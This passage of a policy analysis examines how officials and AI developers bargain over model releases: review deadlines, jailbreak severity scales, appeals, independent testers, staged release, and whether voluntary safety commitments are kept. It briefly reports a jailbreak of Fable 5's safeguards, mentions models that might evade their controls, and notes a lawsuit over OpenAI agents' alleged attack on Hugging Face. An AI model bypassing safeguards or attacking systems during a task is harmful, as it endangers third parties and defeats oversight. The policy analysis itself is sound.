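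Mergers that transfer broadcasting or telephone licences need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Since 2000 the FCC has aimed to finish its reviews within 180 days, but it can pause the clock, and missing the deadline has no consequence. Its review of Skydance's purchase of Paramount, the owner of CBS, passed day 180 in May 2025. In July, Skydance promised in writing to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS and to run no diversity programmes. The FCC approved the deal two days later. In cases like this, the company formally volunteers the conditions, and the FCC relies on them in its approval.

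The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, must meet stricter deadlines set by statute. It has 45 days to review a foreign purchase of an American business, and another 45 to investigate if it still has concerns. It then clears the deal or sends it to the president, who has 15 days to block it.

In hard cases, CFIUS often runs out of time and lets the companies withdraw and resubmit their filing, which restarts the clock. The companies agree because otherwise the committee may advise the president to block the deal. Nippon Steel refiled its bid for U.S. Steel in September 2024, which moved the decision past the presidential election. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review and let the purchase go ahead in June, after the companies signed a national security agreement that gave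 the government a "golden share" with a veto over some decisions. CFIUS can penalise companies that break such agreements, so these terms are voluntary only in that the companies could have abandoned the deal.

A review deadline for AI models would fail in the same way if developers could agree to extend it. Officials would ask for an extension, and the developer would say yes to avoid a refusal. The law could forbid extensions altogether. This would strengthen the developer's position, as Schelling described, because officials gain nothing by pressing a company that can't agree to wait. But sometimes both sides need another week, so allowing one extension, with published reasons, would be a reasonable compromise.

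| Clock | Limit | At expiry | How the agency gets more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug review | 6 or 10 months | Drug stays off the market; agency may miss targets tied to its fees | Rejects the application and asks for more work |
| FCC merger review | 180 days, not binding | Nothing | Stops the clock or lets it run out |
| CFIUS investment review | 45 days, then 45 more | Committee clears the deal or sends it to the president | Lets the companies withdraw and refile |

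### Severity scales and published thresholds

In June 2026, officials and Anthropic had no common measure of how serious the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies then began to draft a common measure of the severity of "jailbreaks", techniques that get past a model's safeguards.

Anthropic proposed four criteria. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the method Amazon reported, based on Anthropic's own test results and Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*.

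| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's method |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools | Very low, if weaker models found the same flaws |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it works for | Low, according to Anthropic |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort turns it into an attack | Uncertain; the prompt was reportedly just "fix this code" |
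| Discoverability | How easily others could find the technique | Probably high, since the prompt was so simple |

A July draft of the scale ran from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to IT Brief New Zealand, a technology news site. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published version 1.0 of its own framework. The framework scores each of four similar measures from zero to three and combines them into a rating from low to critical. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, capability gain limits the other scores, so a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets a low rating however easy it is to use. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and has advised against relying on the framework before then.

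These two scales were written for developers and don't restrain governments, but officials could adopt one and tie each grade to a maximum response. For a low rating, they might be able to require only a report, and for a middle rating, a fix by a certain date. Only a critical rating would allow them to withdraw the model. A developer could then estimate before launch how likely a delay was. Threats over minor flaws would no longer be credible, while a threat over a critical flaw would become more believable because everyone would know that the rules called for it.

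Anthropic's evidence suggests that the June jailbreak would have ranked near the bottom of the scale. This is unsurprising, since Anthropic proposed the scale just after losing its models over that jailbreak. Techzine considered the American response disproportionate, but also saw Anthropic as trying to write the rules for the whole industry.

The scale also leaves out officials' main fear, that one small failure made a larger one likely, because it rates only the jailbreak that someone has found. A score for how well the remaining safeguards hold up under further attack would come closer to measuring that risk.

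Another weakness is that the standard changes with the tools attackers already have. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, Anthropic's draft would treat a model's discovery of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, as a large gain for attackers before the flaw was public but as no gain today, because ordinary scanners can now find it. This makes sense for any single jailbreak. Over several years, though, a careless developer that released a powerful model without safeguards would lower the capability gain of every other company's jailbreaks, and the scale would rate them as less serious just as attacks became easier.

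Officials have reasons to keep their thresholds secret. Classified tests may draw on what intelligence agencies know about particular attackers, and a developer that knows the exact test can train a model to pass it without making it any safer. These are good reasons to hide the test questions, but weaker reasons to hide which kinds of capability count or how much delay each level allows. Officials can publish the thresholds and still keep the test questions secret. The Commerce Department already publishes the performance levels at which a chip needs a licence, even though this lets chip makers design products that fall just below them. AI developers would do the same with their models, and officials would have to revise the levels often.

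### Reasons, appeals and equal treatment

A duty to give written reasons places little burden on a government. An official who orders a delay would state which danger the evidence shows, why a delay reduces it, and what the developer must do to end the delay. An official who wanted something unrelated would have to leave it out or invent a link to the danger. According to Anthropic, the June letter gave much less explanation than this.

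The American government has sometimes had to explain itself even when it acted on national security grounds. After the president ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up its wind farms near a naval training site, a federal appeals court held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and reply to it. The ruling came almost two years after the order, and an AI model delayed that long would be well out of date.

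An appeal therefore matters only if it is quick. Suppose the government orders a 30-day delay, and a panel of judges with security clearances rules on the order within five days and can end the delay if the evidence doesn't support it. The developer's expected delay then depends on the strength of the evidence.

| Evidence for the delay | Developer's chance of winning | Average delay | Most it would concede |
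|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 10 days | $100 million |
| Mixed | 40% | 20 days | $200 million |
| Strong | 10% | 27.5 days | $275 million |

With weak evidence, the developer loses five days for certain and has a 20% chance of losing the other 25, for an average loss of 10 days. The last column still assumes a 50% chance that officials order the delay at all. An appeal reduces the government's leverage most when its evidence is weak and very little when its evidence is strong, whereas a time limit shortens justified and unjustified delays alike.

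Judges who can assess a model in five days would be hard to find. They would depend on expert witnesses, and most of the experts work for the developer or the government. They might defer to officials whenever the evidence is hard to follow, which would leave the developer little chance of winning even with a good case. A panel that erred in the developer's favor could allow the release of a dangerous model. A company might also be afraid to appeal against officials it will deal with again at its next release, and most companies in Noah's survey had kept quiet about the FDA.

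Equal treatment lowers the cost of each day of delay, because fewer customers switch to a rival when officials delay rival models too. If switching accounts for half of the $20 million daily cost, equal treatment cuts the ceiling from $300 million to $150 million. It also protects a company that officials dislike. In June, Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. This doesn't prove that the Commerce Department acted out of hostility, but an equal treatment rule would have forced it to restrict the other models or explain why Fable 5 was different.

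Anthropic has asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, and it would have gained from them in June. But two models with similar scores may have very different safeguards, and officials who could not treat them differently would have to delay a safe model or allow the release of a dangerous one. A rule that let officials treat models differently for stated reasons would avoid most of this problem. Equal delays also burden some developers more than others, because Google can wait far more easily than a start-up with one product.

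### Separating the tester from the decision-maker

If the people who test a model also negotiate over its release, outsiders cannot tell whether an alarming test result reflects the model's capabilities or an attempt to gain leverage. If the roles were separate, a tester would report what the model can do, and another official would decide whether to delay its release and have to explain any departure from the report. The government would gain leverage from a finding of danger, but its threat to delay a model would be hard to believe once the tester had found that model safe.

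CAISI came fairly close to being such a tester, but it was never fully independent. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which shut down Fable 5. Since June 2025, its official duties have included leading unclassified evaluations and acting as industry's main contact in the government, but also representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*.

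CAISI's position has weakened since. In June 2026, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Officials had also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May testing agreements. Two months before that, the White House had asked CAISI's new director to resign within days of his arrival. He had worked at Anthropic, and some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with the company.

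In October, The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed the move was needed. Cairncross and Kratsios come from the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6.

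Critics of CAISI's new, informal reporting line to the White House told the Associated Press in November that politics might now influence decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Supporters replied that being closer to the president could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. A unit this small already has little independence, and a well-funded one inside the White House might do better science. But developers would trust its findings less if they suspected officials of exaggerating, as would the public if it suspected them of hiding a danger.

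OpenAI has lobbied to preserve CAISI's powers. A company could want a competent tester because it produces fair results, or because it is friendlier than the NSA. Testers that rely on companies for access risk being too friendly to them, and moving the testers to the White House doesn't remove that risk.

Drug approval offers some evidence that outside advice needn't weaken safety or slow decisions. The FDA often asks committees of outside experts to vote on a drug, but makes the final decision itself. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, found that the agency usually follows the vote, and that when it doesn't, its decision is mostly more cautious. One study in the review linked a larger share of votes in favour to quicker approval. However, these experts examine trial results that a company has already handed over, and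 don't have to run the tests themselves.

Publishing every result would carry some risk, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks would help criminals. CAISI could publish its conclusion and the general reasons for it, and keep the methods secret until developers have fixed the problem. Separating the tester from the decision-maker also takes time, because the decision-maker has to read and question the tester's report. In an emergency, officials would need to act first and get an independent assessment within a few days.

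### Staged release

A government that can choose only between full release and none will sometimes hold back a model that some people could safely use. Staged release lets those people use it first, which reduces the developer's losses while officials decide on wider release. If the first customers provide 30% of expected sales, a day of delay costs the developer $14 million instead of $20 million, and the ceiling for a 30-day delay falls from $300 million to $210 million.

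But it also makes waiting easier for the government, as the June exemption for trusted partners did, because officials who already have the model have little reason to hurry its release to everyone else. Anthropic was still negotiating over some of Mythos 5's partners when Fable 5 returned to general sale, although GPT-5.6 went from its first customers to a wide release in 13 days.

Staging a release also lets officials bargain over which customers get early access. Published criteria, such as running a hospital or a power grid, would limit this leverage. So would setting an end date for each stage, which officials could extend only by giving written reasons. Some unfairness would remain, because large organisations tend to get access first.

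Developers can also stage a release by restricting what the model does. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wide "safety margin" at launch: its classifiers blocked many requests that were probably harmless to catch the harmful ones. Everyone could use the model for most work, and the company could narrow the margin as it learned more. The government does not have to approve customers under this arrangement. However, users have more requests refused, and the arrangement works only if officials trust the safeguards, which they did not in June.

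### A blocking power in law

Of the proposals, a statute that lets officials block dangerous models and limits how they do it would change the most. Amodei's version, from a June essay that Rozenshtein quotes, would let the government block or deter the release of a model that presents "unacceptable risks" in light of a third-party assessment. It would include protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Unlike licensing, which requires official approval before any release, a blocking power lets developers release a model unless officials make the case for stopping it.

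Supporters of a statute argue that regulating without one is worse. Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that without a legal framework the government can regulate AI companies only through "ad hoc legal contortions" such as export controls and supply-chain labels. He thought this left companies exposed to volatile policymakers. Rozenshtein concluded that if Washington wants to switch models on and off as national-security assets, Congress has to supply standards and a process. A statute would also tell developers the rules before they spend money on training, which would reduce hold-up.

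Opponents worry about speed, as Sacks did over the June order, and about who would use the power. A statute might fix standards that are out of date within a year, as Wu's defence of informal threats implies. It would also remove officials' fear of losing in court, which is one of the few things that restrain them now. A hostile administration could use a clear blocking power more confidently than the legally doubtful one it used in June. Small developers have another reason to worry, because large companies would have the most influence over the details and could most easily afford the tests.

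In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a partial solution, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to put them through an Energy Department testing programme before release, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by the time of the June shutdown. The minimum fine would also be less than 1% of Anthropic's daily revenue in May 2026, so a company in a hurry might pay it. In Britain, the government's September update on AI listed no bill to create the regulator that the select committee proposed.

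A statute would not end informal bargaining. The FDA has had clear legal powers for decades and still obtained promises from Procter & Gamble that no law required. CFIUS negotiates conditions under a statute with fixed deadlines. To limit such bargaining, a law on AI would have to name the conditions officials can attach to a release and forbid them to use other powers, such as export controls, to delay a model for the same reason. Without the second rule, officials who disliked the new procedure could go back to sending letters.

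In the United States, where officials can already stop a release immediately, a good statute would mainly take away leverage that safety doesn't justify. In Britain, it would give the government leverage it has never had, because a developer that now treats UK AISI's advice as optional would face a real threat of delay. The case for such a law is stronger in Britain if the aim is to protect the public, and in the United States if the aim is to protect developers from arbitrary pressure.

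| Design | What it changes in the bargain | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review clock | Caps the length of a delay, if release follows at expiry | Faster drug reviews, but more safety problems in drugs approved near deadlines; companies often consent to restart the CFIUS clock | Rushed or unfinished tests |
| Severity scale with maximum responses | Makes threats over minor flaws less credible | Industry drafts only; no government has adopted one | Misses what a small failure may reveal; standards drift |
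| Written reasons | Makes unrelated demands harder to hide | *Ralls* shows that courts can require them in security cases | May reveal sensitive information |
| Fast appeal | Shortens delays that weak evidence supports | None for AI; ordinary courts have been too slow | Hurried judges may free a dangerous model |
| Equal treatment | Lowers the cost of each day by holding rivals back too | None direct; the June controls hit one company | Less room to respond to differences in safeguards |
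| Separate tester | Makes threats over safe models less credible, and over dangerous ones more so | The FDA usually follows its outside experts; CAISI has lost independence | Slower decisions; sensitive results may leak |
| Staged release | Cuts the developer's losses, but also the government's | GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | Officials gain influence over who gets access first |
| Statutory blocking power | Replaces doubtful powers with defined ones | The FDA and CFIUS still bargain informally under statutes | A stronger weapon if officials misuse it |

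## Whether developers keep their promises, and what makes them

In a negotiation over a release, the developer usually gets what it wants first, because the model goes on sale while the government waits to see whether the company keeps its promise. Suppose officials give up a 30-day delay in exchange for a testing programme they value at $100 million. If there is a 40% chance that the company carries it out, the promise is worth $40 million to them on average. Once the model is on sale, officials also lose the threat that won the promise, unless they keep the right to restrict the model again, as Lutnick did in June.

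Whether developers keep their promises matters for the claim that they concede too much, because a company that delivers half of what it promised has conceded less than its announcement suggests. Weak promises can also hurt the developer, because officials who doubt its word will ask for things they can check immediately, such as a longer delay or a stricter safeguard. A company that could bind itself to its promises might therefore release its model sooner.

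### The record on the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that eventually signed the Biden White House's commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.

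The average company met 53% of the criteria, or 16 out of 30. OpenAI met the most, with 25, followed by Anthropic with 24. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, met four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Scores also varied widely by subject.

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
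| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and got credit anyway |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Share information with governments | 12.5% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic qualified, through their 2024 testing agreements |

The paper also gives 22.9% as the average for protecting weights, but the company scores it reports fit the lower figure.

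The study measures how much an outsider can confirm, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its word. Companies promised to publish something in only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights. Officials may know more than the public, but Wang and colleagues point out that the White House set up no way to monitor what the companies did.

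A high score can mislead as well. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Some promises were so vague that almost any effort met them. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report after six months on what they did about each promise, and make clear what they would have done anyway. By the definition used here, only actions they would not have taken anyway are concessions.

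### Seoul and the pledge to pause

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in Paris the following February. By the spring of 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed had published policies, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI models. xAI published a draft in time for the summit and promised a final version within three months, but took six months to publish it.

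Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. Both could argue their case because the commitments did not say how soon after a release the report was due.

The central Seoul promise is weaker still. Companies agreed to withhold any model whose risks exceed limits they set themselves, and they can change those limits. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

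Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

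Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also cited the lack of progress on federal safety rules. The first argument is reasonable, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. By 2026, keeping the pledge would have cost the company far more, because it had much more revenue to lose and close rivals ready to take it.

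A promise to pause is easiest to make when nobody expects to need it. But Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026, when its old pledge no longer applied. Written promises are therefore an imperfect guide to a company's conduct, since it may do less than it promised or more.

### The Accord of September 2026

The White House Accord that six companies signed on 29 September is about a page long and commits each company to four layers of control. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) reproduces the text.

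1. Internal controls monitor a model during training and use, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the first three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

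Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The Accord doesn't settle most of what would determine whether the controls are effective. It neither sets up a common, government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The auditor's report goes to the company's own board and need not be shown to officials or the public. A board committee may also not be very independent. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he can replace directors who displease him.

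The text also sets no penalty for failure. Gold and Talcott (2026) report in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short. But Duball found in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce the terms.

The White House's wording of the dates set on 3 December, which CNA (2026) quotes, is firmer for some steps than for others.

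| Date | Step | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Companies "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Companies "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls | Companies "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Companies "will aim to" |

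*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. The dates help because anyone can see on 1 January whether a company has announced an auditor, but they don't show whether the auditor is competent or what it may examine. The order is also odd, since companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due.

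Officials have not yet decided what they want from these controls in the long term. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force that set the dates has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on subjects including "model control and accountability". The task force's 120-day term ends in February 2027, after all the dates in the table.

### Deceptive claims

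A company that breaks a public promise may have misled its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. It treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choice. If a developer falsely advertised that outside experts had tested its model, the FTC would have a straightforward case.

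Most safety promises are harder to use this way because they concern future conduct and words such as "robust" have no agreed meaning. Some promises are also made to officials rather than customers, so the FTC would have to show that they influenced someone's decision to buy. A company can avoid deceiving anyone by changing its policy openly, as Anthropic did in February.

The FTC also has limited power to make companies pay. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its quickest way to get refunds for consumers. Cases usually end in a settlement in which the company accepts an order, and the FTC can seek fines if the company later breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. That is a serious penalty even for a large company, but it came seven years after the order,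 and an AI developer would release dozens of models in that time.

Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four leaders of the White House task force, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). So his agency is investigating companies that his task force negotiates with. There is no evidence that officials have offered to drop the investigation in return for promises, but the companies have to consider the possibility.

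Investors and private citizens can go to court without waiting for the FTC. Securities law lets investors sue over a misleading prospectus, which gives a developer preparing to sell shares reason to describe its safety work carefully. Duball reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI already faces a class action over its agents' attack on the software company Hugging Face. The plaintiffs allege a breach of California's computer fraud law, so they don't have to prove that OpenAI broke a promise.

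### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Representative Lori Trahan named the lack of independent auditors to check the companies' safety claims as one of the gaps in American oversight (quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*). Auditors could solve one problem that Wang and colleagues found, which is that a company would help thieves if it published details of how it protects its model weights. An auditor could inspect the protection in private and publish only whether it was adequate.

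Under the Accord, each company chooses and presumably pays its own auditor. This gives the auditor a reason to please the company, which can hire someone more lenient the next year. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested the effect of this incentive in an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Under the ordinary system, factories hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

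The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report wrongly that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

This is good evidence that the source of an auditor's pay affects its findings, although measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether an AI model might evade its controls. The signatories could copy most of the design without a law by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body assign the auditors. A shortage of qualified people would be a bigger obstacle, since many of those who understand frontier models have worked for the companies or hope to.

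Amodei has proposed going further and placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. An auditor who visits occasionally sees mainly the company's own records, while an embedded evaluator with an employee's access could watch a training run, read internal warnings and notice when managers overrule them. The evaluator would also have this access in the months before a release, when the company may already be using the model internally.

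Since the late 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at American nuclear power plants. It moves them after a maximum of seven years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. AI evaluators would need similar protection for their independence. If a company can end their access or stop them from speaking to officials, they can advise it but can hardly hold it to its promises. A company that invites evaluators in also gives them its most valuable secrets, so it will want a say in who they are.

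### Laws that make promises binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It sets few safety rules itself, but requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

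This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can revise its framework if it publishes the change with a justification. It can also keep its more ambitious promises in a different document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with the California law and kept its scaling policy voluntary. Two months later, it dropped the pledge to pause from that policy.

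New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois requires safety audits, and California has passed further laws creating a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. If these auditors must meet a public standard, the companies that signed the Accord could use them and avoid arguments over whether the auditors they chose were independent.

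The fines are small next to the sums at stake. At Anthropic's revenue in May 2026, $1 million was about 11 minutes of sales. Bad publicity and lawsuits may hurt more than the fine, and both are more likely once a state proves a violation.

State laws also depend on Congress not overriding them. Several proposals would override state rules on AI but spare "generally applicable" laws. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* explains that California's SB 53 would probably not qualify, because it imposes requirements specifically on AI companies. A developer that dislikes those requirements can therefore lobby Congress to override them. Congress has so far failed to pass such a measure.

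The European code of practice has a similar effect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, argued in *The Week in AI Governance* that signing the code considerably strengthened the companies' earlier commitments because it added a means of enforcement. He expected that even Anthropic would have to improve some of its practices.

### Penalties agreed in advance

A developer could also agree to a penalty when it makes the promise. If it cares only about money, it will keep the promise when:

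cost of keeping it < chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose a testing programme costs $50 million and the company has a 25% chance of being caught if it skips the tests. The penalty then has to exceed $200 million to deter the company. If a good auditor raises the chance to 80%, a penalty just over $62.5 million is enough. Better inspection can therefore allow a much smaller penalty, which helps because companies will rarely agree to enormous ones.

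American courts enforce damages for breaking a contract that the parties agreed on in advance if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the harm, but not if it is meant purely as punishment. The harm from a skipped safety test is very hard to prove, which is one of the usual reasons for allowing such a clause. The company could deposit the money with a third party at the start, so that nobody has to collect it later.

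A developer that expects to break its promise has much more to lose by accepting a large penalty than one that expects to keep it, so officials can learn something about a developer's intentions from whether it accepts. An honest company might still refuse if it feared a mistaken finding, so the agreement would need a neutral person to decide whether a breach had occurred. Without one, officials can also use the penalty to put pressure on the company. Lutnick's letter of 30 June has this defect, because the Commerce Department both judges whether Anthropic has kept its commitments and controls the licence.

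### When voluntary commitment beats blanket sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which a voluntary promise backed by a penalty works better than punishing every company that takes risks. Two teams race to finish an AI system and win a prize. A safe team pays for precautions and works at normal speed. An unsafe team skips them and works 1.5 times as fast, but if it wins, there is some chance of a disaster that destroys everything it has gained.

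The table uses the paper's main example, in which the prize is 10,000 and a safe team needs 100 rounds. It gives each team's average gain per round and leaves out small running costs and income.

| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe team against a safe one | Usual outcome without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | Both take risks and gain from it |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | Both take risks and lose by it |
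| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Both stay safe |

When the chance of disaster is 60%, each team would do better if both were careful, but either can raise its gain from 50 to 60 by cutting corners while the other is careful. This conflict arises whenever the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Blanket sanctions can prevent risk-taking in that range, but if they are easy to impose and effective, they also prevent it below 33%, where the teams would gain from going faster. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only at the right level of risk, but nobody knows that level early in a technology's life.

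Han and colleagues let teams choose whether to promise safety before the race. Only teams that break their promise are punished, by being slowed down. Teams can follow one of five strategies.

| Strategy | Promises safety? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe signatory | Yes | Stays safe if the rival also promises; otherwise takes risks |
| Punishing signatory | Yes | Does the same, and punishes a rival that breaks its promise |
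| Cheat | Yes | Takes risks anyway |
| Open risk-taker | No | Takes risks without punishment |
| Safe outsider | No | Stays safe regardless |

In a simulation, 100 players met in pairs and tended to copy whoever did best. When the risk was low, players who openly took risks came to dominate. In the lower part of the middle range, signatories who used punishment dominated, and at higher levels of risk, non-signatories who acted safely did. At every level, the outcome was close to the best one for the teams, without anyone having to estimate the risk in advance.

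The promise works in the middle range because signatories race against anyone who refuses to sign, so refusing brings no chance to exploit a careful rival. Breaking a promise brings no advantage either, as long as the punishment is effective. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheating persisted. Punishment by an outside institution produced similar results to punishment by rivals.

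The model's results make Anthropic's revised policy look better than it did above. A company that pauses whatever its rivals do resembles the safe outsider, which loses to risk-takers in much of the middle range. Restraint that depends on what others do can be more stable, but only if the others have made promises and face a penalty for breaking them. The Accord has no such penalty, so the results don't support it in its present form.

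Several of the model's assumptions also fit frontier developers badly. The model assumes a population of 100 that learns by imitation, whereas the half a dozen frontier companies know each other, plan ahead and can change the rules by lobbying. One company that stays out, as Meta did with the European code, can alter the race for everyone. Han and colleagues write that the basic race gives similar results with more than two players, but they leave promises among larger groups to future work.

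Punishment by rivals is also legally risky, because companies that agreed to slow down a competitor could look like a cartel. Crowell & Moring warn that even the Accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued developers over an alleged agreement to pace their work. The players in the model can also tell when a rival has broken its promise, but outsiders could confirm only about half of what companies promised in 2023.

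The model's most serious gap is that it leaves out harm to the public. A disaster costs the unsafe team its winnings and harms nobody else, so when Han and colleagues find that risk-taking is best for everyone at low levels of risk, "everyone" means the racing teams. But an AI system that shut down hospitals would harm people who had no share in the prize. Counting those losses would shrink the range in which companies should be free to take risks, and would strengthen the case for rules that bind companies whether or not they sign an agreement.

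The model's form of punishment carries over well, because the outside institution punishes a team by slowing it down, and a delayed release does the same. A government and a developer could agree that a proven breach of a promise will postpone the developer's next release by a fixed number of days. The government would then use delays to enforce terms the developer had already accepted, and could not use the same breach to demand new ones.

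### From practice to law

Supporters of voluntary agreements reply that it is too early to ask for enforcement, because companies and officials first have to learn which controls work. Legislators can then write the successful ones into law. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start" after the September meeting. According to The Western Journal, the Accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

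Several developers were publishing safety frameworks before California required them, so legislators could copy an existing practice and companies could hardly call it unworkable. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, contains many of the Accord's principles, including outside evaluation. If the companies have auditors in place by January, they will also find it harder to argue that audits are impossible.

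The evidence is much weaker at the federal level. The 2023 signatories promised to keep their commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force, and more than three years later Congress has passed none. Industries also often accept voluntary agreements because they can remove the pressure for a law. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and Johnson described consensus in Congress as "elusive".

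Whether the Accord helps legislators will depend partly on what the companies disclose. If only the boards see the auditors' reports, Congress will learn that six companies hired auditors but not which controls failed. Congress would learn more if the companies published a summary of each audit, which they could agree to do at the meetings on standards they have promised to hold.
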